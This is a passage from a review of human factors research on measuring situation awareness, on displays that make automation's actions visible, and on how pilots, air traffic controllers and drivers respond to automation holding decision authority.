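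This is considerable evidence that SAGAT responds to changes in awareness, but the 94% is probably too high. The prescribed procedure includes analysing each level or question separately, which gives a study several chances to find a difference. Endsley also invented SAGAT, and according to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, all the evidence for its validity in the 14 reviews came from Endsley's two meta-analyses. The over 200 underlying studies are more independent, since they come from many research groups.

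Endsley's other meta-analysis, published in 2020, compared both question methods with self-ratings. A few studies found moderate correlations between SART and the question methods, but most found no significant correlation. Endsley concluded that SART has low validity because it reflects confidence and workload more than awareness. Green and colleagues instead hold that objective and subjective measures capture different information and that neither type is better. The lack of correlation does show that the two measure different things. But if situation awareness means perceiving, comprehending and projecting correctly, a test with right and wrong answers fits the definition more closely, and SART is better seen as measuring how aware people feel.

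The swarm experiment also compared SAGAT with SART, but its result is unclear. Wattearachchi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between the two, which would mean that people who knew more tended to rate themselves lower, yet they describe the relationship as positive. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the result can't be used as evidence for either side.

### Does measured awareness predict performance?

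If these tests capture something important, people who score well on them should also perform well. Endsley reported average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, which are fairly strong for this kind of research. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, pointed out that Endsley averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. Endsley's reason was that not every aspect of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance, but this meant using the results to judge which correlations were relevant.

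The typical study had 24 participants. In a sample of that size, a correlation below about 0.27 fails even the looser of Endsley's two thresholds, so the filter left only larger correlations from such studies in the average. Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the papers and found 241 reported correlations, 124 of which were not significant by the usual test. The average of all 241 was 0.29.

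Endsley had also given each paper a full score for "predictiveness" if at least one of its correlations was significant. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that if the true correlation were 0.29, a study of 24 people would have a 41% chance of finding it significant. A typical paper tested three correlations, so if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 80%. Most papers would therefore get a full score even though most individual tests would not be significant.

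In a larger meta-analysis, Bakdash and colleagues combined 678 correlations between performance and ten measures of awareness, drawn from 77 papers. The average correlation was 0.26, so differences in measured awareness account for about 7% of the differences in performance. Individual correlations could plausibly fall between −0.15 and 0.60. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the association as moderate.

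The swarm experiment produced a stronger result. Participants with higher SAGAT scores got the robots closer to the target, with a correlation of magnitude 0.61. But Wattearachchi and colleagues focused on the second attempt partly because it had more significant correlations, so the true correlation is probably weaker. Choosing an attempt this way is another form of the selection that Bakdash and colleagues criticised.

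The tests can still be useful when their scores are only weakly linked to performance, because performance also depends on skill, equipment and luck, and people can know what is happening without being able to do much about it. Wattearachchi and colleagues mention a study in which a new fighter aircraft improved pilots' SAGAT scores but not their success in missions, partly because the pilots had not yet adapted their tactics. Researchers who show that a display raises awareness cannot assume that it also improves performance, so they have to measure both.

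### Questions for control rooms

The Process Overview Measure is a version of the question method designed for nuclear plants, which have thousands of readings, many of them slow to change. An operator's exact recall of one reading may reveal little, so researchers ask operators in a full-scale simulator whether important readings, such as the pressure in a vessel, have recently risen, fallen or stayed the same. Plant experts choose the readings and decide what counts as a meaningful change.

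In simulator experiments, the measure detected the effects of changes to the control room, and these effects agreed with other results from the same experiments. The experts were also adequately consistent with one another. Trends are only part of what a crew tracks, so another control-room measure, Process Awareness and Situation Understanding, also includes questions about the state of safety functions and of major systems such as the coolant and emergency power supplies. Like SAGAT, both methods depend on the choice of questions, so someone has to decide what a well-informed operator should know, even if the scoring is objective.

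### Eye movements and other signals from the body

Sensors could in principle track awareness continuously without interrupting anyone. Eye trackers are the most common choice and suit control rooms because most of the information there is visual. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* proposes using them to work out which readings operators are attending to, so that an alarm system can take this into account.

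Eye tracking mainly measures perception and reveals much less about comprehension or projection, because an operator can look at a reading without understanding it. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, a systematic review by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, found ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it. At least one eye measure correlated significantly with the scores in only four of them. In all three studies of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, EEG measures correlated with answers to factual questions. Pupil size, heart rate and similar signals also change with workload and stress, so a model that appears to detect lost awareness may be detecting a busy or anxious operator.

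Smith and colleagues made one of the more thorough attempts to predict the SAGAT-style scores from sensor data. Their 31 participants flew the simulated aircraft for 24 minutes while wearing sensors for eye movements, EEG, blood oxygen in the brain, heart activity, breathing and sweat. The researchers reported accuracy as Q², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score.

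| Method of prediction | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single model drawing on all six sensors | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Separate models for the six sensors, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Separate models for EEG and eye movements, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

When the researchers shuffled the scores to break their match with the signals, Q² fell below zero, so the signals carry some information about awareness. EEG and eye movements contributed most. But even the best model left more than half the variation in total scores unexplained, and Smith and colleagues accept that their results may not yet be good enough for real-time use.

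The figures may also be optimistic. The researchers tested the models on scores they had not used to build them, but these came from the same 31 people. Each score was also a moving average over three consecutive pauses, so a test score could share answers with the scores used to build the model. A car or cockpit would need predictions for new users, and these would probably be worse.

### When the situation includes the automation

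The questions in a standard SAGAT test may cover the aircraft, the road or the plant but not the automation that shares control with the operator. An operator could then score perfectly without knowing whether the autopilot was on. Researchers can fix this by including questions about the automation's mode, the reasons for its actions and what it will do next.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, describe a model by Chen and colleagues that supplies a basis for such questions. In this model, people need to know what an automated agent is trying to do, why it is doing it and what to expect from it next. For the leaking tank, the two sets of questions might look like this:

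| Level | About the plant | About the automation |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the water level? | Is the controller in automatic or manual mode? |
| Comprehension | Is the tank losing more water than it should? | Why is the controller opening the valve? |
| Projection | Will the level drop within the next hour? | What will the controller do once the valve is fully open? |

Researchers should score the two columns separately, since people may do well on one and badly on the other. Where control can change hands, they should also ask participants who has it now and what would make the machine give it up. In Smith and colleagues' flying task, participants learned that the autopilot would disconnect if both flight computers failed or if several other aircraft came near, so the researchers could ask them to predict a handover.

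Some of these questions are difficult to mark. A simulator's log records what mode the controller was in and what it did next. For a simple controller, the programmed rule also gives the reason. A system that has learned its behaviour from data may have no such rule, and the explanation on its screen may not be what produced the action. The swarm experiment avoided this problem by asking only where the robots were, how they were moving and where they would be in a few seconds. The list of information on which the questions were based did not include why the robots were moving that way.

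Questions about the automation can also make feedback look more effective than it is. Suppose one group of operators sees the message "opening valve to replace lost water" and another does not. If researchers then ask why the valve is opening, the first group should do better simply because the message contained the answer. With SPAM, they could even read it off the display, which stays on during the question. A better test of whether the message improved their awareness is to ask something it did not state, such as how long the controller can keep compensating or what will happen to the tank afterwards.

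## Does showing what the automation is doing improve situation awareness?

If Norman was right that crews lose track of their aircraft because the automation gives them too little feedback, showing them what it is doing should restore their awareness. It often does, but the gains are uneven, and few of the experiments involved professional operators.

"Transparency" has opposite meanings in different fields. Engineers who build remote-controlled robots call a system transparent when operators can forget it is there and feel they are handling the object directly. Human factors researchers call automation transparent when people can see what it is doing. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, suggest calling this second meaning "apparency" to avoid confusion. They cite MCAS, the automatic flight-control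 function involved in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, as automation that its developers deliberately made invisible to pilots.

### A display built up in layers

The best-known guide to what a display should reveal is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. An agent, in this literature, is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal. SAT's three levels follow Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection:

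- **Level 1:** the agent's current state, goals and plans.
- **Level 2:** its reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities behind its choices.
- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is.

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applied these levels to a display for a robot vehicle that travels with soldiers on foot. The simplest version showed the robot moving along its route and four icons for its battery, mechanical condition, communications and ability to perceive its surroundings. Each icon was green, yellow or red. The next version added coloured regions to the map to mark shelling, radio conditions and terrain, with red for a hazard and green for an advantage. The fullest version added a second set of icons for the robot's expected state at the end of the route and faded any region whose status was uncertain.

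With the simplest version, a soldier might see the communications icon turn yellow without knowing why. The map regions would show that the robot had just entered an area of radio jamming. The extra icons would show whether its communications were likely to get worse before it arrived.

Boyce and colleagues gave each version to 15 students, who watched the robot on six routes and repeatedly answered eight questions along the way. The table gives the average scores on four of the questions.

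| Question | Status only | Status and map regions | Status, regions and projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resource should the robot be least concerned about? | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| What type of hazard did the robot last go through? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

The large differences in the last two rows are hard to interpret because the simplest display did not show hazards. Boyce and colleagues considered it unfair to compare the groups on such questions. On the four questions they kept, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. An overall statistical test found some difference between the groups, but comparisons on the individual questions found none. The hazard questions do confirm that people read and remembered the map regions, which is useful if soldiers need to know why their robot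 is in trouble. They don't establish that the regions gave people any understanding beyond what the display showed.

Adding projections and uncertainty had no detectable effect either. But none of the eight questions was about what would happen next, so the experiment was unlikely to detect an improvement in projection.

SAT levels describe what the display shows, and a person can look at all three without gaining the matching level of awareness. The levels are also hard to apply consistently. Skraaning and colleagues found that designers had placed similar information at different levels, sometimes within a single display. They concluded that it was too early to consider SAT validated. For situation awareness, they found one 2016 study by Selkowitz and colleagues in which several results matched the model's predictions, but the effects were small and other predictions failed.

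### What 17 experiments found

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for experiments that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. They found 17, the oldest from 2014, and about half were military. Eight used SAT. Only nine measured situation awareness. Five of these found an improvement on at least one measure or in at least one experiment, while the other four found no effect. None found that transparency reduced awareness.

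Two of the five came from one team, whose participants supervised several uncrewed aircraft. Awareness improved when the display showed an aircraft's past, present and projected path. It also improved when the aircraft sent messages such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". Such messages make clear to the operator who is responsible for what, which supports what Flemisch and colleagues call control situation awareness.

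Guznov and colleagues had people supervise a robot as it followed a track, and found no effect of more transparent messages on awareness. One version of the robot's messages reported an obstacle on one side and a turn to the other. The more transparent version added that the turn was meant to avoid a collision. Most people would have worked this out for themselves, so we can learn little from the result about explanations that people could not guess.

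Whether a study finds a benefit can also depend on how it measures awareness. Roth and colleagues tested an agent that helped a helicopter crew work with uncrewed aircraft. They added symbols showing which events had led the agent to intervene, what outcomes it predicted and how uncertain it was. With the symbols, crews scored higher on SAGAT's factual questions but not on SART's self-ratings. If SART reflects confidence more than awareness, as Endsley concluded, the crews knew more without feeling better informed, and a study using SART alone would have missed the benefit. The crews also needed less time to check the agent's proposals.

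The review found the clearest benefits of transparency in tasks where people accept or reject a machine's proposals. In three experiments, more transparency helped people accept correct proposals and reject wrong ones. However, only one of the six experiments with this kind of task, by Roth and colleagues, measured awareness, so it is uncertain whether people decided better because they understood the situation better or because the display made wrong proposals easier to spot. Results were also fairly positive when people supervised a machine and could step in. When they only watched, the results were unclear, and most of those experiments did not measure performance.

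In every experiment, the more transparent display showed everything the less transparent one did, plus more information. The designs therefore varied both the amount and the type of information. A gain from adding the agent's reasoning might come from the reasoning itself, or from having more on the screen to prompt questions and checks.

Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other members of the public, and one did not describe its participants. The remaining four used people with relevant experience, but in two of them these were ordinary car drivers. The other two were an experiment with airline pilots, which did not measure awareness, and a set of experiments with nuclear operators. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

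### Feedback in nuclear control rooms

The nuclear experiments are therefore especially valuable. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three of them, all with licensed crews in a simulator of an entire plant.

The first two concerned automation that works on individual pieces of equipment, such as controllers that hold a reading steady, interlocks that block an action until conditions are safe, and protections that act when a limit is reached. A plant has many of these devices, and like the autopilot on Norman's 747, they can change what is happening without anyone noticing. The researchers added information about automatic activity to the operators' usual displays, next to the equipment it affected. They also provided more detailed displays for particular controllers and programs, and visual and spoken messages.

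Operators' SART ratings did not change in the experiment where the feedback reported only what the equipment had done. The next experiment compared spoken messages that included the cause of a failure, spoken messages that left it out, and no spoken messages. Operators who heard the cause rated their awareness higher. This fits Norman's picture of a helpful colleague, who would say that a pump had stopped because its power supply had failed.

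In both experiments, transparency made the work seem less complex to the operators. They also responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations in the plant and completed more of their goals. These performance results are stronger evidence of awareness than the SART ratings, because the SART formula raises the score whenever a task feels less demanding. Operators who noticed more deviations must have been better informed about at least that part of the plant.

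In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the plant's cold-start procedures while operators monitored it and intervened when it was interrupted. Without transparency, operators had to work out what the agent was doing from the plant's readings. The transparent version added displays of the agent's past and current actions, its place in the sequence, the remaining steps and any alerts.

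Skraaning and Jamieson expected the same benefits but did not find them. Transparency had no detectable effect on workload, goal achievement or situation awareness. This time, they measured situation awareness with the Process Overview Measure, which asks about trends in plant readings. Operators with the extra displays noticed fewer deviations and checked the plant less often.

One explanation, from van de Merwe and colleagues, is that operators could not monitor the agent and the plant at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention to the agent. An operator who must infer the agent's actions from the plant's temperatures and pressures has to keep watching them. Bainbridge suspected that people learn less from a display that saves them the work of thinking, which would predict much the same result.

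These results are not enough to conclude that transparency works for small devices but not for agents, because the third experiment differed from the others in several ways. The automation had far more authority, its feedback appeared on separate screens, and the researchers used a different test of awareness. If they had shown each of the agent's actions beside the valve or pump it affected, as they did for the smaller devices, operators might have followed the agent without looking away from the plant. Skraaning and Jamieson recommend only caution about extending the transparency principle to agents.

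The awareness test also measured awareness of the plant, not of the agent. The published results cannot rule out that the operators knew more about what the agent was doing but less about what was happening to the plant. This would be a poor trade-off in a control room, where operators have to notice a dangerous pressure whatever the agent does next.

### Ship navigators and an automatic lookout

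A later experiment had a more favourable result for an agent that plans its own actions. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret a system that steers a vessel clear of other ships and shallow water. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, at four levels of transparency that differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and the data it was using.

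The researchers consulted navigators to decide what the display should show. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, they first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they need to avoid collisions, then developed the display in workshops with five navigators. Van de Merwe (2023) described the display as following the stages of the system's work: detecting objects, forming a picture of the risk, planning a manoeuvre and carrying it out. A navigator could therefore see whether a bad plan arose because the system had missed a ship or because it had seen the ship but judged it harmless.

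Navigators' situation awareness improved with transparency, and their workload did not rise. Heavy traffic generally reduced awareness, but transparency cancelled out this effect on comprehension, so navigators could still follow the system's reasoning in complicated situations. They took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included that reasoning. The researchers warn developers to be careful about using such displays where time is short.

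This is good evidence that experienced people can use a detailed explanation, but weaker evidence about a navigator on watch, because the participants interpreted situations without also having to run a ship. The researchers tested whether participants understood the system's reasoning, so the fuller displays contained some of the answers, as in the squad robot experiment. The nuclear operators had a harder job because they had to follow the agent and the plant at the same time.

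*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024), another study of displays for automatic collision avoidance, had less consistent results. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen. But adding layers did not improve awareness at every level, and participants tended to become passive in their decisions. An explanation can apparently help people anticipate what a system will do while leaving them less inclined to decide for themselves.

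### Information without a recommendation

Most transparent systems explain a recommendation. Some researchers worry that people who are given a recommendation will not study the explanation closely, and think it would be better to give them the information and let them decide. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this by separating the recommendation from the explanation.

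The 142 students each completed 120 missions, choosing which of two uncrewed vehicles to send. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Each mission weighted these factors differently, for example 45% for travel time, 45% for detection and 10% for fuel. Conditions along the route, such as traffic, could improve or worsen a vehicle's scores.

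One group got no help with these calculations. A second group saw bars showing each vehicle's final scores, which the system had adjusted for conditions on the route. A third group also saw how the system had calculated each score from the original figure, with a symbol for each condition and the amount it added or subtracted. If the traffic symbol was missing, these participants could tell that the system had overlooked the traffic. Everyone completed half the missions with a recommended vehicle and half without. The recommendation was correct 82.5% of the time.

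When people received a recommendation, those who also had the extra information chose correctly in 91% of missions, about half a standard deviation better than those without it. When there was no recommendation, people with the information were right 86% of the time, not significantly better than those without it. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the information improved decisions only when it accompanied a recommendation.

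Their results are not enough to conclude that the information helps more when there is a recommendation, because they did not find a significant difference between its effects with and without one. The experiment does count against their original prediction that the information would be more useful without a recommendation.

People were slightly better at judging whether the system's information was accurate when they had no recommendation (94%) than when they had one (93%). This was the experiment's closest measure of situation awareness, and the difference is too small to matter much in practice. It only weakly supports the worry that recommendations stop people from thinking. Participants also had to judge the information's accuracy after every mission and got feedback on their answers, which would have encouraged them to check it even when they had a recommendation.

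### The cost in workload and reading time

Extra information could raise workload by giving people more to read, or lower it by leaving them less to work out. Van de Merwe and colleagues use "free lunch" to describe the hope that transparency can reduce automation's harm to situation awareness without giving up any of automation's benefits.

Their review gives some grounds for this hope. Only two of the 17 experiments found an increase in workload. In one, by Guznov and colleagues, a robot's longer messages gave people more to read, but the increase was mainly in ratings of physical effort, which is odd for this kind of task. In the other, each look at a squad robot's display lasted longer when the display contained more symbols. Comprehension and projection also improved, so the longer looks may simply be the time it took to learn something. Several other experiments found that workload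 fell, including one in which an automated wingman told a pilot when it was supporting the pilot or correcting an error.

How a display presents information may matter more than how much it presents. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, correct decisions took an average of 14.2 seconds without extra information, 19.9 seconds with the final scores alone and 15.7 seconds with the full calculation. Workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 51, 59 and 53 respectively. Gegoff and colleagues credit simple symbols for making the full display easier to use than the partial one. People who saw only the final scores also had to redo the sums to check them, while those who saw the full calculation could look for a missing symbol or a wrong number.

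In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), transparency made people check the automation less, but it did not make their decisions more accurate or change their workload. Checking less saves time, and it does no harm if the explanation already contains what people would have looked up. But Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) note in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that transparency can also make people more inclined to agree with advice, which is a problem when the advice is wrong.

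People already doing several things at once have the least time to read what the automation shows them. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, November 2025) reports a study of 24 US Army aviators doing four tasks together: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on target and managing fuel. When the estimated workload became too high or too low, the automation either suggested taking over or returning a task, or did so without asking. Half the sessions included an extra panel showing the workload estimate, a short forecast and the thresholds at which the automation would act.

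The table gives the average SAGAT scores for comprehension and projection, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Who decided on the handover | Comprehension, no panel | Comprehension, with panel | Projection, no panel | Projection, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aviator | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| The automation | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The panel reduced comprehension, especially when the automation acted without asking. According to the report's summary, it also reduced projection, but projection was higher on average with the panel. The summary's claim that the panel raised workload is doubtful too. The aviators rated their workload about the same with and without it, and on average they watched the warning lights slightly better and combined the tasks more efficiently when they had it. The report's advice to hide such information by default is therefore based mostly on the fall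 in comprehension.

Who decided on the handover affected comprehension more than the panel did. Scores averaged about 0.84 when the aviators decided and 0.64 when the automation did. This may be because one of the comprehension questions was about which tasks the automation had recently taken over, and people are more likely to remember a handover they decided on themselves.

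## Do people object to automation that holds more authority?

The Army aviators kept better track of the automation when they decided on handovers themselves. People may also value making such decisions for its own sake. Researchers have looked for this preference in what people say about automation, in how much control they feel while using it and, much less often, in how they use it.

### Pilots prefer to give consent

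Olson and Sarter, in *Automation management strategies*, surveyed 206 airline pilots about three ways of working with automation. Under management by consent, the automation can't act until the pilot approves, as at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. Under management by exception, it can start an action on its own, and the pilot steps in only if something looks wrong. The third was full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason.

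The pilots' preferences shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. Giving consent takes attention, and the pilots seem to have weighed that demand against the value of making the final decision.

Requiring consent also gives pilots advance notice of an action, in addition to authority over it. Automation had surprised 78.2% of these pilots at some point, and some may have wanted consent to avoid another surprise. Level 6.5 would give them the warning without the veto, but it was not among the survey's options. Authority probably explains a good part of the preference, since the pilots themselves named control, but it is impossible to tell from the survey how much.

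Many of the pilots also thought that overriding the automation was too difficult, too easy, or both. Pilots could presumably trigger an effortless override by accident, which may explain why even people who value control complained that it was too easy.

Olson (2001) explains in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that difficult overrides matter because a captain is still legally and morally responsible for the flight when a machine can block the captain's inputs, but loses some of the power to meet that responsibility. This breaks Flemisch and colleagues' rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority. Olson adds that machines can limit a pilot's authority without physically blocking anything. An aid's reasoning may be too complicated for the pilot to check its advice in time, or the aid may take too long to reprogram. In one study Olson cites, more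 than 75% of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation were about reprogramming it rather than taking manual control.

Olson's main example is an Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya in 1994, killing 264 people. During the approach, the copilot accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot adjusted the trim to make the aircraft climb while the pilots pushed the other way, and its design at that time meant they could not overpower it with the controls. The aircraft pitched up until it stalled. The pilots had the authority they needed, since they could have disengaged the autopilot, but they did not do so because they lacked the information to work out what it was doing.

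### Controllers want to keep the decisions

Air traffic controllers have a reputation for being choosy about automation. In the doctoral thesis *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, Bekier looked for the "tipping point" between no automation and full automation at which they stop accepting it. In an online survey about fictitious tools, controllers stopped accepting automation when the tool took over the decision-making. The usual predictors of acceptance, such as trust and job satisfaction, explained only 4 to 7% of the variation in their willingness to accept the tools. The tipping point was the same when Bekier repeated the exercise with people who were not controllers, so professional pride can't be the whole explanation. The resistance may also be sensible, since the trade-off in the 2014 meta-analysis was steepest where automation helped to choose the action.

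Interviews with 20 air traffic controllers suggest a simpler motive, that controllers want to keep the work they enjoy. In *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) found that controllers were most motivated by radar work, including spotting and resolving conflicts between aircraft. Their most common dislike was having no traffic. They wanted automation to take the boring, standardised tasks and leave them the conflicts. All 20 denied that automation could do their core tasks better than a person, but Bekier and colleagues concede that the question was leading. Authority was also far from the controllers' only concern, as 45% of their criticisms of existing tools were about how awkward the tools were to use.

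People can become less accepting of automation once they have tried it. In *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure*, 40 people trained on a computer-based air traffic control programme and did one exercise with automated help and one without. After working with the automation, they preferred a lower maximum level of automation than before. This aid may not have been very good, but the result is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which people judge tools they have only imagined.

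There is less evidence of what controllers do, and it is harder to interpret. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* describes an earlier project in which researchers showed controllers 256 solutions that were replays of their own earlier ones. The controllers rejected 61 of them, or nearly a quarter. They may have been inconsistent from one day to the next, or some may have disliked getting a solution from a machine. They were free to refuse any solution, so the machine's authority did not vary and cannot explain which ones they rejected. The rejections alone therefore don't show that controllers objected to the machine's authority.

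### Speed limiters in cars

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in cars offers a cleaner comparison, because engineers can build it with very different amounts of authority. The system identifies the local speed limit and can warn a driver who exceeds it, make the accelerator pedal push back, or prevent the car from going faster.

Authority made a modest difference to drivers' responses in *ISA in the USA?*, a survey published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that compared these versions. Over 60% of the drivers asked about a warning agreed that it would be acceptable or that they would keep it on, compared with around 50% for the pedal and the limiter. That gap nearly disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups. With the same adjustment, drivers were 21% more likely to say they would leave the pedal on than the limiter.

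The speed at which the system stepped in mattered more. Only a quarter to a third of each group would accept a system that intervened at one or two miles per hour over the limit. Nearly 80% of the warning group and more than half of the other groups would accept one that intervened at ten over, according to Digital Dealer, a trade publication. With the higher threshold, the system would act against the driver's wishes less often, though it could still do the same things when it intervened.

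Drivers' acceptance of ISA did not always match how they said they would use it. Frequent speeders were 20% less likely than others to find ISA acceptable, but about as likely to say they would keep it switched on. About half of the drivers in the pedal and limiter groups expected to override it frequently. These are all predictions, and most of the drivers had probably never driven with the system.

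A British trial put speed limiters into cars that people used for their everyday driving. Drivers could override the limiter by pressing a button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator hard to the floor (ISA-UK, *Results of Field Trial 1*). The researchers expected the limiter to reduce drivers' perceived behavioural control, a questionnaire measure of how far people think a behaviour is in their own hands. They were somewhat surprised that it hardly changed, as in their earlier trials (ISA-UK, *Results of Field Trial 3*). The overall results cover only 79 drivers, but the finding recurred across the trials (ISA-UK, *Overall Field Trial Results*).

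The override is the most likely explanation. The limiter could hold the car's speed down, which Flemisch and colleagues call control authority, but the driver kept the authority to override it, which they call change authority. People may care much more about being able to take back control than about how much of the task the machine is doing at any moment. A proper test would compare these drivers with others who had the same limiter but no override.

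Katteler (2005), in *Driver acceptance of mandatory intelligent speed adaptation*, studied 120 Dutch drivers who spent six weeks using a speed limiter they could not override, and describes the dilemma such limiters create for governments. A mandatory limiter may improve safety more than a permissive one, but it risks losing public support because it restrains people. In a simulator experiment, *Effectiveness and Acceptance of Adaptive Intelligent Speed Adaptation Systems*, mandatory control reduced speeds more than a system that adapted to the driver and the situation, which cut maximum speeds by an average of 5% and average speeds by 3%. The trade-off was similar in Itoh and Inagaki's study, where drivers preferred the stiffening wheel but the automatic override protected them better.

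### Feeling in control

Surveys depend on what people are willing and able to say. Psychologists who study the sense of agency ask a narrower question, whether people feel that they caused an event. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, distinguish the feeling of controlling one's own body, which healthy people rarely lose, from the much more easily disturbed feeling of controlling external objects, such as a car.

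Researchers can measure people's sense of control by asking them to rate it. Ratings are easy to collect, but participants who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to give each a different number, even if the conditions felt the same. Many researchers therefore also use *temporal binding*. When people cause something to happen, they tend to perceive the action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

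In the original procedure, participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds and report where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. They first give baseline reports for a key press that has no effect and for a tone that sounds by itself. Then they press a key that causes a tone 250 milliseconds later, and report the time of the press in some blocks and of the tone in others. Suppose a participant's baseline reports are accurate, but she now places the press 20 milliseconds too late and the tone 50 milliseconds too early. For her, the gap has shrunk from 250 milliseconds to 180, so the binding is 70 milliseconds. Researchers take a larger shift as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. In a simpler version, people estimate the length of the gap.

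### Agency across four levels of automation

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used the simpler version to test whether automation weakens the feeling. Thirteen people with no particular expertise in flying supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on the route, somebody or something had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. The software always detected the conflict. The rest of the work varied:

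| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision and setting | Computer | Computer | Participant |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A green light and a sound marked the moment of engagement at every level. After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and participants estimated the delay. After each block of nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

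With each step up in automation, participants estimated longer delays and gave lower ratings of having caused the manoeuvre. At the lower three levels, they always finished by pressing the same button, but they felt less responsible for the result if the computer had chosen the heading, and less still if it had also set it. The confirmation and the result message stayed the same throughout, so these comparisons come closer than the surveys to separating the effect of authority from that of feedback.

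The effect did not appear at the shortest delay, which Berberian and colleagues had not expected from earlier work. They suggest that binding occurs within a time window that depends on the task. They also report an average correlation of −0.84 between the two measures within each person. But that figure comes from only four points per person, and any two measures that both change steadily from level to level will correlate strongly. A more basic problem with the ratings is that participants who reported causing less when the computer was doing more were correct.

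### Agency that survives heavy assistance

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found a very different pattern. In two experiments, each with 30 participants, people used a joystick to try to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The computer quietly reduced their errors. If a participant was 100 pixels off target, 33% automation displayed the cursor 67 pixels off, and 90% automation displayed it 10 pixels off. Under full automation, the cursor stayed on target whatever the participant did. Some trials had negative automation, which made the errors larger.

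Ueda and colleagues did not use temporal binding, but asked participants after each trial to rate their control over the cursor from 1 to 7. The ratings were higher with 33% automation than with none. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, they did not differ significantly from the ratings for fully manual control, and they fell below the manual ratings only at 95% and under full automation. Participants' ratings of their own performance kept rising up to full automation.

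Ueda and colleagues explain this with two sources of agency. People compare what they expect their movements to do with what they see, and they take credit for good results. A little assistance improves the result without producing an obvious mismatch. At 95%, the cursor's movement depends so little on the joystick that people can no longer believe they are controlling it.

The participants did not know that the computer was helping, and the experimenters hid the cursor for the first five seconds of each trial to keep them from noticing. This ignorance may have preserved their sense of control, so the result is awkward for anybody who hopes that transparency and a sense of control go together. Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment by Inoue and colleagues in which assistance raised people's sense of agency even after the experimenters had told them about it, but that finding was for assistance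 in general, not for automation at 90%.

The two studies conflict less than their results suggest, because they varied different things. Berberian and colleagues took whole stages of the task away from participants, starting with the decision. Ueda and colleagues left people steering the whole time and corrected the outcome, so a 90% correction is not equivalent to nearly full automation on the scale of automation levels. Up to that point, their participants could still believe that the cursor was moving as they intended, while Berberian's participants were carrying out the computer's decisions. This agrees with Bekier's tipping point and suggests that people mind losing the decision more than getting a lot of help carrying it out.

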